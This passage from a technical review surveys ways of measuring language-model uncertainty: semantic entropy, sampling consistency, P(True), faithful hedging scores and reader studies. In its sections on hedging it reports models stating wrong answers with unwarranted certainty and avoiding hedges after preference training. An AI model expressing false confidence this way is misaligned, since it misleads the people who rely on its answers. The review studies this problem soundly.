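Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the test was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of answers with a human rater's. Three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement, and none was best in every comparison. Two of these methods use implication, and the third uses the similarity of the answers' numerical representations.

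The test can also be too strict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although they didn't conflict.

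### Semantic entropy on ten samples

The largest group's share ignores how the remaining answers divide. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses every group. If $s_k$ is the share of the samples in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k.$$

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The table uses illustrative counts to show several ways that ten samples could divide.

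| Samples in each group | Largest share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

A model that answers G12C six times and G12D four times has the same largest share as one that answers G12C six times and gives four unrelated answers once each, but a lower entropy. Entropy isn't a probability of being right, so researchers have to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before they can check its calibration. It is also calculated for the question rather than for each answer, so in the first case it is 0.67 whether the system shows the user G12C or G12D.

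Kuhn and colleagues' original version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers and 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the samples in each group, as in the table, works about as well and needs only the model's text.

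Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790 with ten samples across 30 combinations of six tuned open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and five sets of questions. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states 0.687. The models answered in sentences, where paraphrases are common, so there were many equivalent answers to group.

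Longer texts need an extra step, because a regenerated paragraph may cover different facts or put them in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little online coverage and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a program generated questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy, averaged over these questions, identified false claims better than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

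### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so another sample may well give a different answer. If the model repeats a misconception in every sample, the samples agree perfectly and the semantic entropy is 0.

Suppose the samples are unanimous on 75 of 100 questions, and on 15 of those 75 the model always makes the same mistake. All 75 answers get a confidence of 1.0, but only 80% of them are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change this. A researcher with labelled questions could replace 1.0 with 0.8, which would make the average confidence match the accuracy, but nothing in the samples distinguishes the 15 wrong answers from the 60 right ones.

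### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature changes how often samples agree, even though the model stays the same. If a model gives the two possible one-token answers to a question probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1, the first answer's probability is 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always gives the first answer, so confidence measured by agreement would be 1 for every question.

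Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy works best at an intermediate temperature, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual fixed temperatures produce confidence that is poorly calibrated and discriminates poorly, and that fitting a single temperature improved both. Fitting the temperature requires labelled questions, which makes sampling somewhat less appealing, since it otherwise needs no labels.

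Other sampling settings also affect how often samples agree. Tian and colleagues used each commercial model's default settings, which for Claude included top-p sampling at 0.7. This restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. A first token with a probability of 0.72 is therefore always chosen, so agreement among Claude's samples overstated the model's confidence. The GPT models' defaults had no such cut-off.

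Using too few samples also inflates confidence, because the largest group of answers is often the largest partly by chance. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the expected share of the larger group is 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50. Agreement among a few samples is also weak evidence that the model always gives the same answer. If it gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will still agree on the usual answer 35% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for semantic entropy, but they measured how well it ranked questions, which requires less precision than calibration.

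### When sampled confidence is calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of sampling more fairly, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and five worked examples in each prompt. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated at almost every size, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

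Their explanation makes precise the earlier argument that miscalibration raises the training loss. Let $c$ be the total probability of all replies in the largest group. Now multiply the probability of each of those replies by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The confidence becomes

$$c' = \frac{c\,e^{\tau}}{c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c}.$$

In the earlier example, where answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right only 60% of the time, a $\tau$ of −0.44 lowers the confidence to 0.60. We calculate that this would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment can lower its loss, even when $\tau$ can depend on $c$. They can't prove that pretraining finds every such improvement.

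The model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate from the start how likely its answer is to fall in the largest group. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict Qwen2.5 models' final answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning tends to prevent this early estimate, because the answer may not be settled until the end.

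The argument also depends on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned to imitate example replies, and one given preference training after that fine-tuning. Imitation training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, and the imitation-trained version stayed better calibrated than the preference-trained one, which was badly calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that preference training harms calibration more than instruction training in general does.

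### How P(True) turns a verdict into a probability

P(True) is a hybrid: the researcher asks for a verdict in words, as for verbalized confidence, but reads it as a token probability. As with option letters, researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the two verdicts to add up to 1. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, write the confidence in an answer $\hat y$ to a question $x$, reached by reasoning $r$, as

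$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, \hat y)}{P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, \hat y) + P(\text{no} \mid x, r, \hat y)}.$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.06, $c$ is $0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90$. Equivalently, $c = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the raw score (logit) of "yes" minus that of "no". A $\Delta$ of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a $\Delta$ of 7 gives 0.999. Tuning that widens the gap between the two logits therefore pushes P(True) toward 0 or 1.

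The *EPICAR* paper calls this quantity "verbalized confidence", although the model's text never includes a number. This is another case where studies use the same name for different measurements.

### Self-evaluation in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on their base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They used five tasks: trivia, predicting the last word of a passage, arithmetic, school mathematics, and writing short Python functions. They sampled the models' answers at temperature 1.

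Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples of judged answers made it reasonably calibrated but improved AUROC much less. The models could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the examples mainly helped them use the probability scale. The examples came from the same test as the questions, an advantage a deployed system may not have.

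The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they were their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

Performance improved further when the prompt also showed other samples. In one example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe was the third US president after seeing five "brainstormed ideas": Thomas Jefferson twice, and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model can see which answers recur, so this version of P(True) includes some of the information that sampling consistency uses. Showing the samples helped a lot on the three tasks with short answers and less on mathematics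 and code, where two correct solutions may look quite different.

### Sampled verdicts on ChatGPT

Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) by sampling too. They asked ChatGPT for the verdict repeatedly and counted how often it replied "True". The table compares this method with their others, before any recalibration.

| Method on ChatGPT | ECE: TriviaQA | ECE: SciQ | ECE: TruthfulQA | Selective accuracy: TriviaQA | Selective accuracy: SciQ | Selective accuracy: TruthfulQA |
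|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), sampled verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| Verbalized confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |

Sampled P(True) came last in every column, but this is weak evidence against the standard method. Counting verdicts discards most of the detail in the probability. An answer with an actual P(True) of 0.97 would get ten "True" verdicts out of ten, and so a score of 1, about 74% of the time. As on SciQ, ECE and the Brier score were nearly equal on the other two question sets, a sign that almost all the confidences were 0 or 1. The comparison also covers only one model, and the prompt had none of the examples that Kadavath and colleagues had found necessary for good calibration.

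### P(True) in six languages

Later results show that extreme verdicts also occur when P(True) is read directly from the model instead of estimated by counting. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, took such direct readings from ten tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language used to ask for the verdict. They used six languages for each, so every model gave 36 answers to each question and judged each answer six times.

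The questions came from TriviaQA, a translated version of MMLU called MMMLU, and LSQA, a new set of questions about the history and culture of places where the six languages are spoken. The table gives averages over all models and language combinations. Its last column is the highest average Brier score possible if every combination's confidence equalled its accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant, at most |
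|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 51.1% | 0.799 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| MMMLU | 52.3% | 0.691 | 0.369 | 0.377 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 31.6% | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.216 |

P(True) ranked the answers fairly well on LSQA and TriviaQA, but its Brier scores were worse than a constant confidence would have achieved. ECE and the Brier score were again almost equal, which suggests that most confidences were near 0 or 1. With models like these, P(True) therefore needs to be recalibrated before it is used for anything other than ranking answers.

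Changing the language of the verdict request doesn't affect accuracy, because the answers stay the same. It moved average ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by no more than 0.02. On all three question sets, ECE was lowest with French requests and highest with Korean or Chinese ones. These shifts are small compared with an ECE of about 0.3, so language explains little of the poor calibration, but the P(True) of an individual answer could change completely. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the request was in English or French and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The model always had to reply "True" or "False" in English, which may account for some of the difference.

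On LSQA and TriviaQA, asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the verdict request raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 but did not improve calibration.

The choice of grader mattered more than the language of the request. On MMMLU, accuracy was 19.8 percentage points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones when a program graded the answers by matching option letters. The gap shrank to 3.8 points when a language model graded them. In a sample that human reviewers also checked, the language model accepted 66.0% of the MMMLU answers, while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. The 19.8-point gap may be too high, because reviewers found serious translation errors in many of the non-English questions.

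### Consistency on long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues found an even worse result for P(True) on long answers. Many of their 12 tuned and reasoning models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1, and the calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between P(True) and accuracy. By contrast, the base models tested in 2022 gave P(True) values clustered near 50% when the prompt had no examples.

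The same collapse appeared in a separate test of option-letter probabilities, where many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed this pattern, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models kept their probabilities more spread out. Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot recover information from collapsed scores. This is true if the scores are identical, but values such as 0.9991 and 0.9999 can still rank answers even though they fall in the same bin of a calibration plot. AUROC would show whether they do, but Müller and colleagues chose not to use it as a criterion.

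Sampling consistency was the only well-calibrated method in the study. It measured confidence in an answer as the share of ten samples that agreed with it. Samples agreed if they gave the same final answer, even if their reasoning was completely different.

This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that sampling was unreliable in tuned models and after step-by-step reasoning. The studies' different measures of calibration may partly explain the conflict. Müller and colleagues use the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always 20 points above confidence. A high correlation would therefore not reveal underconfidence like that found by Nakkiran and colleagues on school mathematics, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others.

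In the multiple-choice tasks, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options in a separate prompt. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option in every sample would be unanimous and right 75% of the time. The arithmetic tasks avoid this problem because they had free numerical answers, and consistency tracked accuracy there too. The evidence that agreement rises with accuracy on long answers is therefore fairly strong, but it is less clear that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

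Each of these tasks had a final answer that a program or model could extract and compare. Müller and colleagues warn that grouping would be harder for open-ended replies, and that an ambiguous question can produce disagreement even when each answer is reasonable. They kept the sampling temperature fixed, so their results don't show how much calibration depends on it.

### Comparisons at similar cost

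In most comparisons, sampling consistency uses far more computation than the other methods. On the hardest questions in Müller and colleagues' study, ten samples took about 24,000 tokens on average. For P(True), the model had to generate one answer, reread it and generate one more token.

Two comparisons come closer to equalizing computation, but their results differ. Farquhar and colleagues gave P(True) worked examples and a list of alternative answers, so it also required extra samples, but semantic entropy still had the higher AUROC. P(True) improved with model size, so it is unclear whether the gap would persist in today's much larger models. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification tasks, however, both a single stated percentage and the average of four had higher AUROCs than agreement among four samples. Tasks with labels such as "positive" allow few different wrong answers, so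 the samples often agree whether or not they are right.

Extra samples can also improve the answer itself. In *EPICAR*, Yeom and colleagues trained models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge their own right and wrong solutions with "yes" or "no". On competition problems, the AUROC of these judgments rose from 0.727 to 0.797 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.544 to 0.595 for Llama 3 8B. The researchers then sampled several solutions to each problem and chose the answer by a vote, weighted by the model's confidence in each solution. With the more capable models, ten samples gave the same accuracy as 30 samples after standard training on correct solutions alone. The smallest Llama model, which solved only about 3% of the problems, gained no accuracy from the training, and its ECE rose from 0.841 to 0.871.

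## Language studies of hedges in model answers

To test whether hedges such as "probably" are calibrated, researchers have to turn each one into a number, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

### From a phrase to a number

Researchers can assign a probability to a hedge by asking people what probability the phrase suggests to them, as in the survey that Tian and colleagues used for phrases chosen from a fixed list. For hedges in free text, they usually have a second language model rate how certain the answer sounds, as in the 80-model comparison where hedges did best on average. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) instead defines a marker's confidence as the accuracy of the model's answers that contain it, regardless of what the phrase suggests.

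Suppose a model attaches "very likely" to 100 answers and 60 of them are right. If surveyed readers take the phrase to mean 85%, the model is overconfident by 25 points. If we instead set "very likely" to 60% to match the model's record, the same answers are perfectly calibrated. Using the survey value tests whether the phrase would mislead an ordinary reader, while the fitted value shows what the phrase means to someone who already knows how this model uses it.

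Tian and colleagues tried both mappings. They fitted the second on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. Each cell below gives the result with survey values, then with fitted values.

| Model | TriviaQA: ECE | SciQ: ECE | TruthfulQA: ECE | SciQ: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.062 → 0.058 | 0.166 → 0.064 | 0.306 → 0.125 | 0.703 → 0.674 |
| GPT-4 | 0.051 → 0.056 | 0.148 → 0.028 | 0.241 → 0.082 | 0.835 → 0.828 |
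| Claude 1 | 0.053 → 0.074 | 0.253 → 0.089 | 0.443 → 0.139 | 0.664 → 0.623 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085 → 0.060 | 0.238 → 0.049 | 0.381 → 0.099 | 0.756 → 0.738 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.179 → 0.077 | 0.071 → 0.019 | 0.376 → 0.047 | 0.603 → 0.590 |

Fitting cut ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ by more than half without changing what the model was asked to write. It lowered ECE in 13 of the 15 cases, but it also lowered selective accuracy in 13 of the 15. A mapping that kept the phrases in the same order would not have changed the ranking of answers, so the fitted values probably reordered some phrases. Rare phrases are the likely cause, because a phrase that appeared only once among the fitting questions got a value of 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

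Comparing fitted phrases with raw percentages would also be unfair, because most of the phrases' apparent advantage comes from the fitting. Temperature scaling, which also needs labelled questions, lowered the ECE of ChatGPT's stated probabilities on SciQ to 0.084, almost as low as that of the fitted phrases.

Judge models also make errors. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compares several judges' ratings of hedged text with average human ratings, and reports that a small model trained for the task had substantially lower error than large models prompted to do it.

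### Matching accuracy or matching the model's own uncertainty

A hedge such as "probably" can be accurate in two senses. It can match the facts, so that hedged answers are right about as often as readers expect. It can also match the model's own uncertainty, appearing when the model would sometimes give a conflicting answer if asked again. Researchers call this second property faithfulness.

A model with a misconception can be faithful without being calibrated. If it repeats the same wrong answer in every sample and states it without hedging, its wording matches its certainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. They consider faithfulness the more attainable goal, because a model can report how certain it is of an answer without knowing whether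 the answer is correct. Faithful hedging would also keep many correct but uncertain answers that a system would lose by abstaining.

Studies of faithfulness usually measure a model's "own uncertainty" by how much its sampled answers agree, but agreement changes with temperature, so the uncertainty has no single fixed value. A hedge that is faithful to the samples at one temperature may be too cautious at a lower one.

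### Decisiveness and the cMFG score

The standard measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They split a reply into assertions and give each one two scores. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion judging only from the reply. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the assertion. This is looser than grouping by mutual implication, since "1961" and "August 4, 1961" don't contradict each other. For a reply $R$ with $n$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

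$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_j) - \mathrm{conf}(A_j)\bigr|.$$

In the paper's example, a reply about Barack Obama first states that he is an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." To illustrate with invented scores, the first assertion has a confidence and decisiveness of 1.0, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5. If 18 of the 20 samples are compatible with 1961, confidence in the date is 0.9 and the reply's faithfulness is $1 - (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.80$. Stating the date without a hedge would have scored 0.95, so needless hedging lowers the score. If only ten samples were compatible, the hedged reply would score 1.0 and the unhedged one 0.75.

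Averaging this score over a dataset would reward models for being confident. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 for every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average across the bins. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges has a cMFG of about $\int_0^1 v\,dv = 0.5$, however confident it is.

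Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline score for hedges unrelated to confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds that a score of 0 means hedges run opposite to confidence. Neither interpretation is always correct. We calculate the following scores for confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| How the model hedges | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1.00 |
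| Every answer sounds 50% certain | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness is random, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Every answer sounds 80% certain | 0.66 |
| Every answer sounds fully certain | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness is 1 minus confidence | 0.50 |

A model can thus raise its cMFG score from 0.50 to 0.66 by adding the same mild hedge to every answer. Papers that report cMFG should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, much as papers that report ECE should also report AUROC.

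Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three early Gemini models on factual questions, including many about obscure subjects. With an ordinary prompt, the models produced no hedges and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions. Adding worked examples to the instruction lowered that score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. In plots of two of the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, so part of these gains may come from hedging more in general.

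Yona, Geva and Matias wrote in 2026 that current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, but they gave no breakdown by model. The table above shows that a model whose hedges carry no information could score anywhere in that range.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses cMFG\*, a newer variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence the model shows. If that range is 0.5 to 1, a model that never hedges scores about 0.75, so values of cMFG and cMFG\* are not comparable.

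### The confidence behind each hedge

Low faithfulness might mean only that models use hedges differently from people. A model could write "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, and readers who knew this could still rely on the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

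In one study, researchers told models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They measured a model's confidence in each sentence by whether further samples contradicted it. For each hedge that a model used at least ten times on a dataset, they averaged its confidence in the sentences containing that hedge. They treated sentences with no hedge as a separate category. They then used each average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

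When the new sentences came from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When they came from a different dataset, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. One reason for the larger errors is that the confidence behind a hedge varies with the difficulty of the task. In seven of the 13 models, the average confidence behind a hedge correlated above 0.6 with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so "probably" tends to accompany higher confidence on an easy dataset than on a hard one.

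The table gives results for five of the models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidences within a dataset, divided by their mean. The last two columns show how well the order of the hedges agreed between datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
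|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Liu and Cohan conclude from the low spread that models barely distinguish one hedge from another, using them at similar levels of confidence. But five hedges spaced evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 would have a spread of 0.20, and we wouldn't expect confidence much below 0.5 from a model that gives its best answer each time. The evidence is clearer for the two newest Gemini models, which have a spread of only 0.08. They also had the smallest prediction errors within a dataset, which may be because nearly all their hedges accompany similar confidence, making that confidence easy to predict.

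The rank correlations are stronger evidence, but they mostly show that the difference between hedging and not hedging carries over from task to task. The choice between "probably" and "possibly" is much less informative. The order of the hedges looked fairly stable in 11 of the 13 models, with correlations of 0.68 or more, but the correlation dropped sharply in four of the five models shown once Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences.

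Prompting did not fix this. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses instructions that tell a model it has accurate insight into its own certainty. Liu and Cohan note that such prompts make hedges more faithful, judged by how people read them. But when they tried one of these prompts on four models, the spread fell in all four, including from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How people and models read probability words

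People disagree about what hedges mean, which limits any mapping from phrases to numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was, in steps of five percentage points. Always guessing the most common answer for each of the 14 phrases would match a randomly chosen person's answer only 27.6% of the time. Participants matched one another 17.6% of the time.

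Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested agreed with the population better than individual people did, and GPT-4 reached 24.4% agreement. The models did worse when the test was repeated with true and false trivia, which the models could judge for themselves. The question was still only what the speaker believed, but for the six best models, the average number they gave the same phrases was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. In another test, with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models again gave higher numbers when the statement was true.

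This bias adds to the earlier doubt about the 80-model comparison. The judge there could answer most of the questions itself, so it may have rated "probably" as more certain when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

In a larger test from August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate 11 words and phrases from 0 to 100 without any surrounding statements, and compared the answers with norms from 20 older studies of people. Collectively, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. They rated the other positive and negative expressions somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. People's answers for this word tend to split between values near zero and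 values near 50.

A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model would assign to the word. Petridis and colleagues suspect that the upward shift is larger for negative words, but the extra shift averaged only 2.1 points and was of borderline statistical significance ($p = 0.05$).

Another test measured how consistently each model converts between numbers and phrases. The model received a number, chose a phrase for it, and then, in a separate query, converted the phrase back to a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had average errors above 25 points, which is the error that always answering 50 would give.

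Some error is unavoidable because words express probabilities only coarsely. With $k$ evenly spaced values, the average error is at least $25/k$ points. For GPT-5.4, which used nine values, that minimum is 2.8 points, and its actual error was 5.0. A small vocabulary therefore adds only a few points of error for strong models. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that models are worse at using "likely" at the right moment than at knowing what it means.

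### Reluctance to hedge

In most of these experiments, the prompt asked for hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, also tested models without such a request, using 284 exam questions and nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023. Markers of certainty or doubt appeared in 5% of the answers to a plain prompt and in 65% of the answers when the prompt asked for them.

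Across all the prompts that asked for markers or step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt and 25% for guessing. The markers therefore carried some information about correctness, but almost half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

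Zhou and colleagues trace this reluctance to preference training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards. The researchers also gave an open reward model short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Leng and colleagues had found that reward models favour high stated confidence scores, but in ordinary prose this model scored replies with no marker above even those with "I'm certain".

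In the human preference data used to train that reward model, expressions of doubt were also slightly more common in rejected replies (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). These comparisons don't control for whether the hedged replies were also worse answers.

### What readers do with hedges

Readers tend to treat a plain statement as an expression of certainty. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which they saw only the opening of an AI agent's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The players relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and looked up about 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of doubt.

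In a second version, new groups of 25 saw full answers and got feedback over 50 rounds. When the agent's markers always matched whether it was right, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though the markers had become reliable. Players who instead saw five hedged right answers recovered fully, from 66% in the early rounds to 98% in the later ones. The groups were small, but the result suggests that early overconfidence makes people distrust later hedges too.

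In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured by option-letter probabilities for exam questions and by P(True) for trivia.

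| Model and questions | AUROC: model's own probabilities | AUROC: readers of its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the results in both columns come from a harder mix of questions than in everyday use.

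In a second experiment, the models had to begin their responses with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Both the phrase and the length of the explanation strongly affected how much people trusted the answer. Longer explanations raised trust without helping readers spot errors. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

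Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit the model's probability, with "not sure" for low values and "sure" for high ones. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. No participant used a system that hedged consistently, so this simulation can't show how trust would develop over time. The improvement also came from hedges that the researchers matched to token probabilities and P(True), not hedges the models chose. Readers' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, probably because most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

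## Experiments on reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and ordinary models can do the same when prompted. The probability of the answer's tokens then depends on the chain as well as on the question. If $r$ is a chain, the model's overall probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r).$$

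Token probabilities read after a single chain measure only $p(y \mid x, r)$. In an invented example, a model attempts the same geometry problem ten times. Six chains arrive at 12 and four at 15, and after each chain the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer it has just derived. Sampling consistency is only 0.6 for 12 and 0.4 for 15, because the model's uncertainty is in which chain it writes, not in the last step.

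A model also states its confidence after the chain, but the chain may contain reasons for doubt. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, for example, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a model to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. They interrupted its reasoning at successive points and had it answer immediately, and each time it correctly answered Cleisthenes. Its stated confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. A one-sided argument for a wrong answer could just as easily raise the stated confidence, so theory alone can't show whether reasoning helps verbalized confidence.

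### Answer probabilities after a chain of thought

The most direct evidence on token probabilities comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four open models with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. The questions covered pet breeds, general knowledge (OK-VQA), university-level problems (MMMU-Pro) and visual mathematics (MathVista).

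The paper's main metric is the prediction rejection ratio. It is 1 if rejecting answers from least to most confident removes all the errors first, 0 if this works no better than rejecting at random, and negative if it works worse. The table gives this ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, for the same model with step-by-step prompting, and for the reasoning-trained version. The paper calls P(True) self-reported confidence.

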